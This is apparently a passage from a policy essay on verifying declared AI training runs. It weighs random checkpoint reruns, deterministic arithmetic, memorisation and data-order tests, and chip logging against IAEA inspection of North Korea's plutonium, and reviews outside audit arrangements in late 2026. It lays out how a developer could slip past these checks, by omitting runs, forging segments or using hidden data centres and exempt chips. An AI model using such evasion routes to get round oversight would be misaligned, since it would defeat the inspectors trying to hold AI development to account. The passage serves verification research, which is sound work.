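Jia and colleagues had the inspector rerun the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, where they expected a forgery to be easiest to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests picking segments at random instead, which makes the chance of catching a false one easy to calculate. Suppose k of a run's n segments are false and the inspector reruns m of them. Each segment she picks is genuine with probability 1 − k/n, so:

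chance of catching at least one false segment ≈ 1 − (1 − k/n)^m

If 50 of 1,000 segments are false, rerunning 20 gives a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one, and rerunning 60 gives a 95 per cent chance. The table shows how many reruns are needed for other shares of false segments.

| Share of segments that are false | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
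| 50% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

In a long record, the number of reruns needed depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on how many segments there are. The formula slightly overstates the reruns needed because it allows the same segment to be picked twice. If 10 of 1,000 segments are false, an inspector who never repeats a segment needs about 205 reruns, not 230, for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. The formula also assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. If that happened only half the time, she would need about twice as many reruns.

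Random sampling is poor at finding a small false part of a training record. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 0.2 per cent of its chip time. If only that part of the record were false, an inspector sampling the whole run evenly would need about 1,150 reruns for a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Sampling each stage separately would work much better.

The developer must also commit to the record before it knows which segments the inspector will choose. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a design in which the developer combines the hashes of all the checkpoints from one pass through the data into a single code and publishes it. A random number generated after publication then determines the selection. The developer keeps the selected segments and deletes the others. This saves a lot of storage, but nobody can later test a deleted segment that turns out to matter, whereas the IAEA can return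 to stored samples.

Saving checkpoints takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3 would take up about 1.3 terabytes. An exact rerun also needs the optimiser state (the running averages that many training methods carry from step to step), which can take more space than the weights.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) reports a small trial of the random draw on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights. After the record was sealed, a random generator chose ten places to check. The verifier accepted the first seven, rejected the eighth and stopped, after rerunning 34 steps. A separate test showed that another of the ten would also have failed. The trial shows that the whole procedure can run on a model of this size, but the training took only about six minutes, and a single draw cannot establish a detection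 rate.

### Why two chips can disagree

A rerun often gives slightly different weights even when the record is accurate, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. According to *Verde* (2025), even the arrangement of numbers in one chip's memory can change the order of addition.

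Jia and colleagues measured how these differences build up over 78,000 steps of training on a small image-recognition network. On their scale, 1 is the distance between two models that started from different random weights and trained separately. Repeating one step gave an error of 0.001, but repeating the whole run gave 0.955, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as a separately trained one. Software settings that limit randomness reduced the error to 0.57 for this network, but they slowed training and did not help with a larger network.

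Rerunning short segments works much better. Even with one checkpoint per pass through the data (every 390 steps), the error stayed well below 1. The inspector still has to set her tolerance above the normal error, so a false segment that differs by less than the tolerance will pass.

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to remove the differences. The trainer computes each layer with 64-bit numbers and rounds the result to 32 bits. Two chips nearly always round to the same number, but they can disagree when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two possible values. The trainer logs which way it rounded in those cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

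They tested this on three types of Nvidia chip, with a 23-million-parameter image model and a 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. The final weights matched exactly for every pair of chips. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, or roughly 40 gigabytes for one pass through a small collection of Shakespeare. The auditor needed only about 20 of the logged values at each step, but the trainer could not tell in advance which ones.

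An auditor who has repeated the entire training run can use exact matching to find the first false step. She compares her hash with the trainer's at the halfway point. If they match, the first false step is in the second half; if not, it is in the first. She keeps halving the part that contains it, so 2,000 checkpoints take about 11 comparisons. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government routinely repeating entire runs would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers together. For a large model, it makes more sense to combine exact arithmetic with random sampling.

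Newer work has made exact arithmetic more practical. *Verde* describes a library of common operations that always add numbers in the same order on any chip. *OPEN-1B* (2026) comes with tools for rechecking any step of one model's pre-training on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors or Apple computers. *CertiSum* (2026) takes advantage of the 4-bit numbers that some developers now use for training. Sums of such short numbers often need no rounding, so their order makes no difference. When a sum would need rounding, the software uses a slower exact method. It reports identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips, however the work is divided among them, and it was often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. An inspector with tools like these would not need a tolerance or the same brand of chip as the developer.

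### Protecting the developer's secrets

Few companies would hand a full transcript to an outsider. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests giving the inspector only hashes at first. The developer would later load the files onto an offline cluster of chips that both sides trust. The inspector would learn whether the files matched the hashes and passed the tests, without seeing the files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also relies on a shared data centre, and says that partial reruns there could check practically every property of a training run.

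A cryptographic proof could in principle show that the training was correct while revealing nothing else, but producing one has been extremely slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about five months. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is much faster, at 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, because it proves something narrower. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some test sequences, and the proof shows how the model performs on them. This could expose a false claim about what a model can do, but the proof does not show how the developer trained the model.

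### Traces of the training data

Choi and colleagues developed a cheaper test that looks for signs of the declared data in the checkpoints. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, then gradually loses this advantage as it trains on other text. They measure the effect with the loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts a text better:

memorisation of a text = average loss on held-out text − loss on this text

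Held-out text comes from the same source as the training data, but the developer keeps it out of training. If the record is honest, memorisation of each segment's data should on average be highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. If the developer invented a checkpoint, that peak should be missing.

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. The peaks appeared where they expected. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of open models whose developer, EleutherAI, has published the exact order of the training data. It was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

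An inspector can run the test on 1 per cent of the text in each segment. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks need 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training. For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, that would be about 35,000 chip-hours, or $70,000 at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed.

A variation of the test estimates how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The inspector looks at how much memorisation of each text rises during the segment. She finds the level that separates the bottom 10 per cent of held-out texts from the rest, then counts how many of the declared texts fall below it:

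largest share skipped ≈ share of declared texts below the level / share of held-out texts below it

If 4 per cent of the declared texts fall below the level, the developer could have skipped up to 40 per cent of all the declared texts. The true share may be lower, because some texts leave a weak trace even when the model has trained on them. In tests with 20 random seeds, Choi and colleagues left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's data, and the estimates consistently separated these segments from complete ones. They recommend rerunning any segment that looks suspicious.

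The memorisation test cannot find data that the developer added without declaring it, because the inspector does not know which text to look for. Choi and colleagues added 50 per cent more text of the same kind, or 5 per cent of computer code, to one segment out of 18, and the test detected neither. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and rerunning the segment exposed both additions. All of these checks could miss a modest addition to a few segments, so an incomplete transcript can pass. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden triggers inserted through a small amount of data.

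They also suggest a way to stop a developer from choosing a convenient data set after training. The developer calculates a random seed from the hashes of all its data, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the data would change the order completely. If the checkpoints show traces of the declared order, it would be extremely hard to find another data set that fits them.

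This does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data do not exist when training begins. A developer can still record each attempt as it happens. In *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a verifier replayed the recorded actions from small reinforcement-learning runs and checked that they led to the same results and rewards. Each entry's hash depended on the one before, so altering an entry later would break the chain. According to the paper, however, these checks do not show that the logging software recorded the attempts accurately.

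### Traces of the order of the data

The order of the data can also leave a mark on the finished model, because later training data tend to leave a stronger trace in a language model than earlier data. An inspector can look for this mark without any checkpoints. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether one model derives from another's training run. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing shows through the new.

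The inspector takes a sample of passages from the original run and notes where each came in the order. She measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage and calculates the correlation between this probability and the passage's position. The test requires that the original developer shuffled the data at random. If the suspect model is unrelated to that run, any correlation is due to chance, and she can calculate the exact probability of a correlation at least that large, called the p-value.

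The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. To get a p-value of one in a hundred million from a correlation of 0.01, an inspector would need about 315,000 passages. Some passages are easier to predict than others, and subtracting the predictions of an unrelated model removes much of this variation. In the experiments, this cut the number of queries by a factor of ten.

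Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters.

| | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models tested | 29 | 12 |
| Tokens queried for each model | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Results | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but 4 | p-value below 10⁻⁴ for all, and below 10⁻¹³ for all but 3 |

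At a threshold of 10⁻⁸, the test would have missed six of the 41, or about 15 per cent. It would wrongly link an unrelated model only about once in a hundred million tests. The weakest results came from three small Pythia models that predicted text much worse than the model they started from. Further training did not easily erase the trace. One OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, although detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries.

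The test also contradicted a published training record. Researchers had been using a model called pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how training works. According to its documentation, it was trained on a version of the Pile, a large text collection, from which EleutherAI had removed duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its predictions matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. That is too small to be explained by chance, so the model was almost certainly trained on the version with duplicates. The most likely cause is a mix-up, since EleutherAI published both orders and had little to gain from a false label.

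The same test might have helped in the dispute over Solar Open 100B. If that model had been a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, it should have carried traces of the order in which Zhipu used its training data for the original. But the inspector would have needed to know that order, and companies usually keep such information secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles.

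The task is harder if an inspector has only text that a model has written. One version of the test counts short phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, and needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of training with the data reshuffled, then compares how well the original and new models predict the text. With two such models for comparison, 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave a median p-value of about 0.001, but the results varied widely.

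*Fresh in memory* (2025) suggests that a model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text, may also show the order of its training. A model was fine-tuned in six stages, each on different material. Its average activations on test prompts about each stage's material lay along a straight line in the order of training. This is a little like the americium clock, but it gives only the order, not dates. The paper raises the possibility of recovering the order of pre-training data in a similar way, which would be more useful to an inspector.

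### Logging at the chip

All these methods start with a model or record that the developer has disclosed. To find undeclared training, Shavit proposes that chips keep a log. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of the copy. An inspector would later check a random sample of chips for tampering and read their hashes, and the developer would have to provide a training transcript that accounted for each hash. The method needs a register of who owns which chips, so that a developer could not leave some out.

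The number of chips to inspect follows from the same formula as the number of segments to rerun. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95 per cent chance of taking at least one in 30 days. Suppose a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. The chance that a randomly chosen chip has evidence of this is:

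314/100,000 × 0.95 ≈ 0.3%

The inspector would need to check 771 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of finding one with such evidence. Shavit gives figures for other sizes of run:

| Size of run | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, out of 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, out of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
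| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The largest runs are the easiest to find because they use the most chips. Chips also run well below their rated speed in practice, so a run of a given size would use more of them than the table assumes. But Shavit counts only snapshots taken after a run has passed the size limit, so the 90 per cent chance applies to runs at least twice the limit.

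Shavit also estimates the staff needed to monitor 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

This design exists only on paper, and Shavit acknowledges several obstacles. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The built-in software would have to identify which part of the memory held the weights. It also could not easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. A developer could then use the exempt chips for an undeclared training run.

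*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and estimates that it would take one to five years. Other proposals differ mainly in how much a chip would reveal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) covers both detailed logs of an entire run and a device that would confirm only that the owner had followed a set of rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes trustworthy measurements of how long chips ran and how much work they did, which would give an inspector independent figures for the compute arithmetic.

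*Training Witnesses* (2026) combines hardware records with recomputation. Its verifier first checks that the records came from approved software. It then confirms that the finished weights belong to the recorded run, and that the recorded changes follow from the declared training method. These checks would make it harder for a developer to show the inspector an accurate record of a different model.

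An inspector could also avoid relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would sit on a data centre's connection to the outside world, hash all the traffic and timestamp it. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. One device could cover thousands of chips, including older ones, but only if the data centre had no other way to move data in or out.

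## Which parts of the plutonium method carry over to AI

The IAEA's case against North Korea's declaration rested on four features of plutonium production, and settling it depended on a fifth condition:

- Reprocessing leaves traces.
- The traces show when it happened, which fuel it used or how much plutonium it produced.
- The operator cannot alter all the traces and keep them consistent.
- Inspectors can collect the traces without relying on the operator.
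- If a mismatch remains unexplained, inspectors get further access.

At Yongbyon the first four held well enough to contradict the declaration, but the fifth failed.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares nuclear inspection and AI in detail, but uses the North Korean case only briefly, as an example of inspections that found more than their designers intended. Baker does not break that case into premises, so the comparison here is an inference from the 1992 evidence and not his argument.

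Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI treaties, provided governments prepare by developing acceptable ways to inspect chips and by starting with a limited inspection system. But he doubts that sampling carries over, writing that environmental samples have "no obvious analogues for AI". He is thinking of uranium enrichment plants, whose particles inspectors can detect from some distance, and a training run releases nothing comparable. The IAEA's key swipe samples, however, came from inside a plant that North Korea had declared. Baker's doubt therefore applies more to finding a hidden training run than to checking a declared one.

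### What a hidden training run leaves behind

A declared model carries traces of its training data and even of the order in which the data were used. But a hidden training run may leave no trace in that model, just as hidden fuel may leave no trace in the declared plutonium.

The IAEA found signs of hidden campaigns because some of the dust in the glove boxes did not come from the declared campaign. On an AI chip, however, the next job overwrites the memory, so an inspector who examined the chip a year later would find no sign of the earlier run. A data centre keeps evidence of a run only if somebody has set up hardware or software to record it.

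If the developer used the hidden model's weights or outputs to make the declared model, the declared model may contain traces of the hidden model. But the inspector could not test for the order of the hidden model's training data without a record of that order.

A large hidden run also leaves evidence outside any model, because somebody has to buy the chips, supply the electricity and build the data centre. Baker points out that only a few companies make high-end chips, whereas uranium and the equipment to process it come from many places, so chips may be easier to count at the source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which he wrote with four colleagues, lists people who might know about a secret data centre, including construction, maintenance and purchasing staff.

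Isotope analysis could detect a billionth of a gram of undeclared plutonium but could not distinguish grams from kilograms. Accounting for chips, by contrast, measures how much computing took place. It is best at exposing large violations and can miss a small run altogether. For example, suppose an inspector can account for the work of a 100,000-chip data centre to within 5 per cent, an error equivalent to the work of 5,000 chips. If these were Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, they could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, around 19 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

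### Dating a model

Americium builds up in plutonium at a fixed rate that the operator can't change. Model weights contain nothing similar that could date their training. They can show that a model learned one text before another, but not when it learned either, and anyone can change the date on a file.

An inspector can still put limits on when training finished. A model that can describe an event in June without looking it up must have been trained partly after that event. If the developer gave an outsider a hash of the weights on 1 September, those weights existed by then, so training finished between June and September. A developer could train on old text or delay depositing the hash, but that would only widen the range without making it false. The developer also couldn't later backdate a model whose hash it had never deposited.

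If the inspector knows the order of the training data, methods for checking AI training may identify a source better than the 1992 methods, which could not show which reactor had made the extra plutonium. The AI methods are no better at measuring amounts, because an inspector cannot tell from a model's weights how many tokens it was trained on.

### Records that are hard to rewrite

North Korea could not easily make the dust, the waste and the plutonium product match a false history. An AI developer has more control over its files, because it can delete a checkpoint without leaving physical residue, and a copied file is identical to the original.

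A missing file is also weaker evidence of concealment than a buried waste tank. Developers delete data to save space or protect customers' privacy, and some promise not to keep customers' data at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that developers could delete sensitive data kept for inspectors after a few days if no discrepancy has appeared. This would protect privacy, but an inspector who became suspicious a month later could no longer check the data.

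Forging a full training transcript is much harder than deleting one, because the declared steps have to reproduce the declared weights. But a developer does not need to forge anything if it can present an accurate transcript of one run and leave out another run.

Three kinds of record could supply part of what radioactive decay supplied in 1992:

| Record | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
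| Hashes that the developer deposits with an outsider during training | The developer cannot later rewrite the files or give them an earlier date | The developer can deposit false files or leave out a whole run |
| Electricity bills, cloud accounts and chip sales that other companies keep | Independent evidence of how many chips there were and how long they ran | The records do not show what the chips computed, and a state may control the companies |
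| Logs that chips, or devices attached to them, make automatically | A lasting residue of work on those chips | Somebody may tamper with the hardware or use unregistered chips |

Baker gives a tamper-evident log of chip activity as an example of what a treaty could require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that building such features into chips poses severe security problems, partly because the states involved may not trust the suppliers.

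Hashing and hardware logging also have to be set up before training begins. The americium at Yongbyon had been building up since the plutonium was purified, so the IAEA could investigate that period even though nobody had prepared for it. An inspector who arrives in 2028 to check a 2026 training run will have only the records that somebody kept.

### Evidence the developer does not control

IAEA inspectors took their own swipe samples at Yongbyon, and a swipe from a glove box would not have helped anyone build a bomb. With AI, the developer initially holds almost all the detailed evidence and has a strong reason not to share it, because that evidence includes the final checkpoint, which is the product itself.

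Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a milder version of this problem. Baker describes inspections under New START, a US–Russian treaty, in which the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

Researchers disagree somewhat on how much AI inspections can rely on technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that shows compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Its report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), examines ways to check several possible agreements. IAPS, a think tank with two contributors to the report, describes the analysis in its summary as making pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without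 forcing companies or states to reveal secrets.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart put more weight on access. They say that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for them. This seems right for present activity, since an inspector on site can count chips, look at the cabling and install a meter. It is less convincing for past training, because access to a data centre does not restore deleted records.

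*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features inside chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and his co-authors say the methods that rely on chips, network devices and sensors can probably be circumvented until much more research is done. The other three methods could start sooner, but they depend on whether people who know about a violation will reveal it. To make it safer for them to do so, a developer could be required to send relevant employees regularly to a building the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time so that a whistleblower would not stand out. A state that split up the work and chose loyal staff might still keep a violation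 secret.

Independent layers help only if they cover every way of cheating. The paper distinguishes between false statements about declared work, undeclared work in known data centres, and hidden data centres. A developer that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false training transcripts but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30 per cent. In the IAEA's terms, excellent checks on a declaration's correctness cannot make up for poor checks on its completeness.

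### After an unexplained mismatch

The IAEA had a legal right to request a special inspection in North Korea but no means of forcing the country to allow it. Baker's history suggests this was a general weakness. Special inspections are rare, and states widely regard them as appropriate only when credible evidence of a violation already exists. The agency did not carry one out in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to many more places, often at 24 hours' notice.

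The agency has also depended on governments to tell it where to look. Baker counts four states in which it investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, including North Korea, he says it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. North Korea is a doubtful example, since inspectors never established what the two suspected sites contained. Still, an AI inspectorate would probably need such tips too, because weights and transcripts do not show where a hidden data centre is.

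Some of the follow-up requires no physical trace. When the IAEA asked Syria about certain materials, officials said they were for radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed their purpose as acid filtration. An AI inspector could likewise ask a developer what its unexplained chip-hours were for and compare the answer with a cloud provider's records.

A treaty could also make refusal a violation in its own right. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions this option and notes that inspectors could also presume that a party which refuses to co-operate is hiding something. The IAEA's Board relied on the first, narrower option when it reported North Korea in 1993. The presumption of hiding something is riskier with AI, since an honest company may refuse in order to protect its models. That presumption would be fairer if the company had already turned down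 a way of checking that kept its secrets safe.

How an international body should respond to possible violations is largely unsettled. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves this question for future research, including how to match the response to a violation's severity. It also calls for exercises in which people try to evade the proposed checks. These would show how often honest developers fail a test, which inspectors need to know before they treat a mismatch as suspicious.

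### Outside access at the end of 2026

According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as the ability to independently attest to a system's key properties, including how it was trained. The arrangements that American companies and governments announced in the autumn of 2026 mostly serve other purposes.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document. Each company is to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the company's safety controls, monitoring and detection systems work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common, government-appointed auditor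 and no single testing method.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor with this task might come across a false statement about past training, but would have no particular duty to look for one.

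Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could see more. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The evaluators do not have access to the model's architecture. They would need it to rerun part of the training, and probably to check the declared FLOP, so they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff for both.

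| Arrangement | What outsiders can examine | If they meet a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA in North Korea, 1992–93 | Declared sites, samples and records; other places through a special inspection | The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whether a company's safety controls work | No legal penalty |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | METR can object to redactions in public |
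| US–China dialogue | Nothing inside either country's laboratories | Neither side has promised inspections |

Only the EU's AI Office has powers over developers that resemble the IAEA's legal rights.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and compares it unfavourably with the teams of examiners at large banks. In North Korea, small teams found a serious discrepancy, partly because a few samples carried information about the whole plant. Six people reading a company's internal documents have no such shortcut unless they can choose their own tests.

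The evaluators' independence is another concern. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties.

Staff are unlikely to help inspectors much if they do not know what they may safely tell them. In October, OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.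 METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with employees.

Governments give each other even less access. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal AI agreement. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

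Even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

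Early US–Soviet missile agreements had no inspections either. Baker recounts that the Soviet Union rejected inspections for fear of spying, and that the two sides accepted them only in later treaties. But the early agreements did set limits that each country could check by satellite, whereas the United States and China have not yet agreed on any limit on AI training for inspectors to check.
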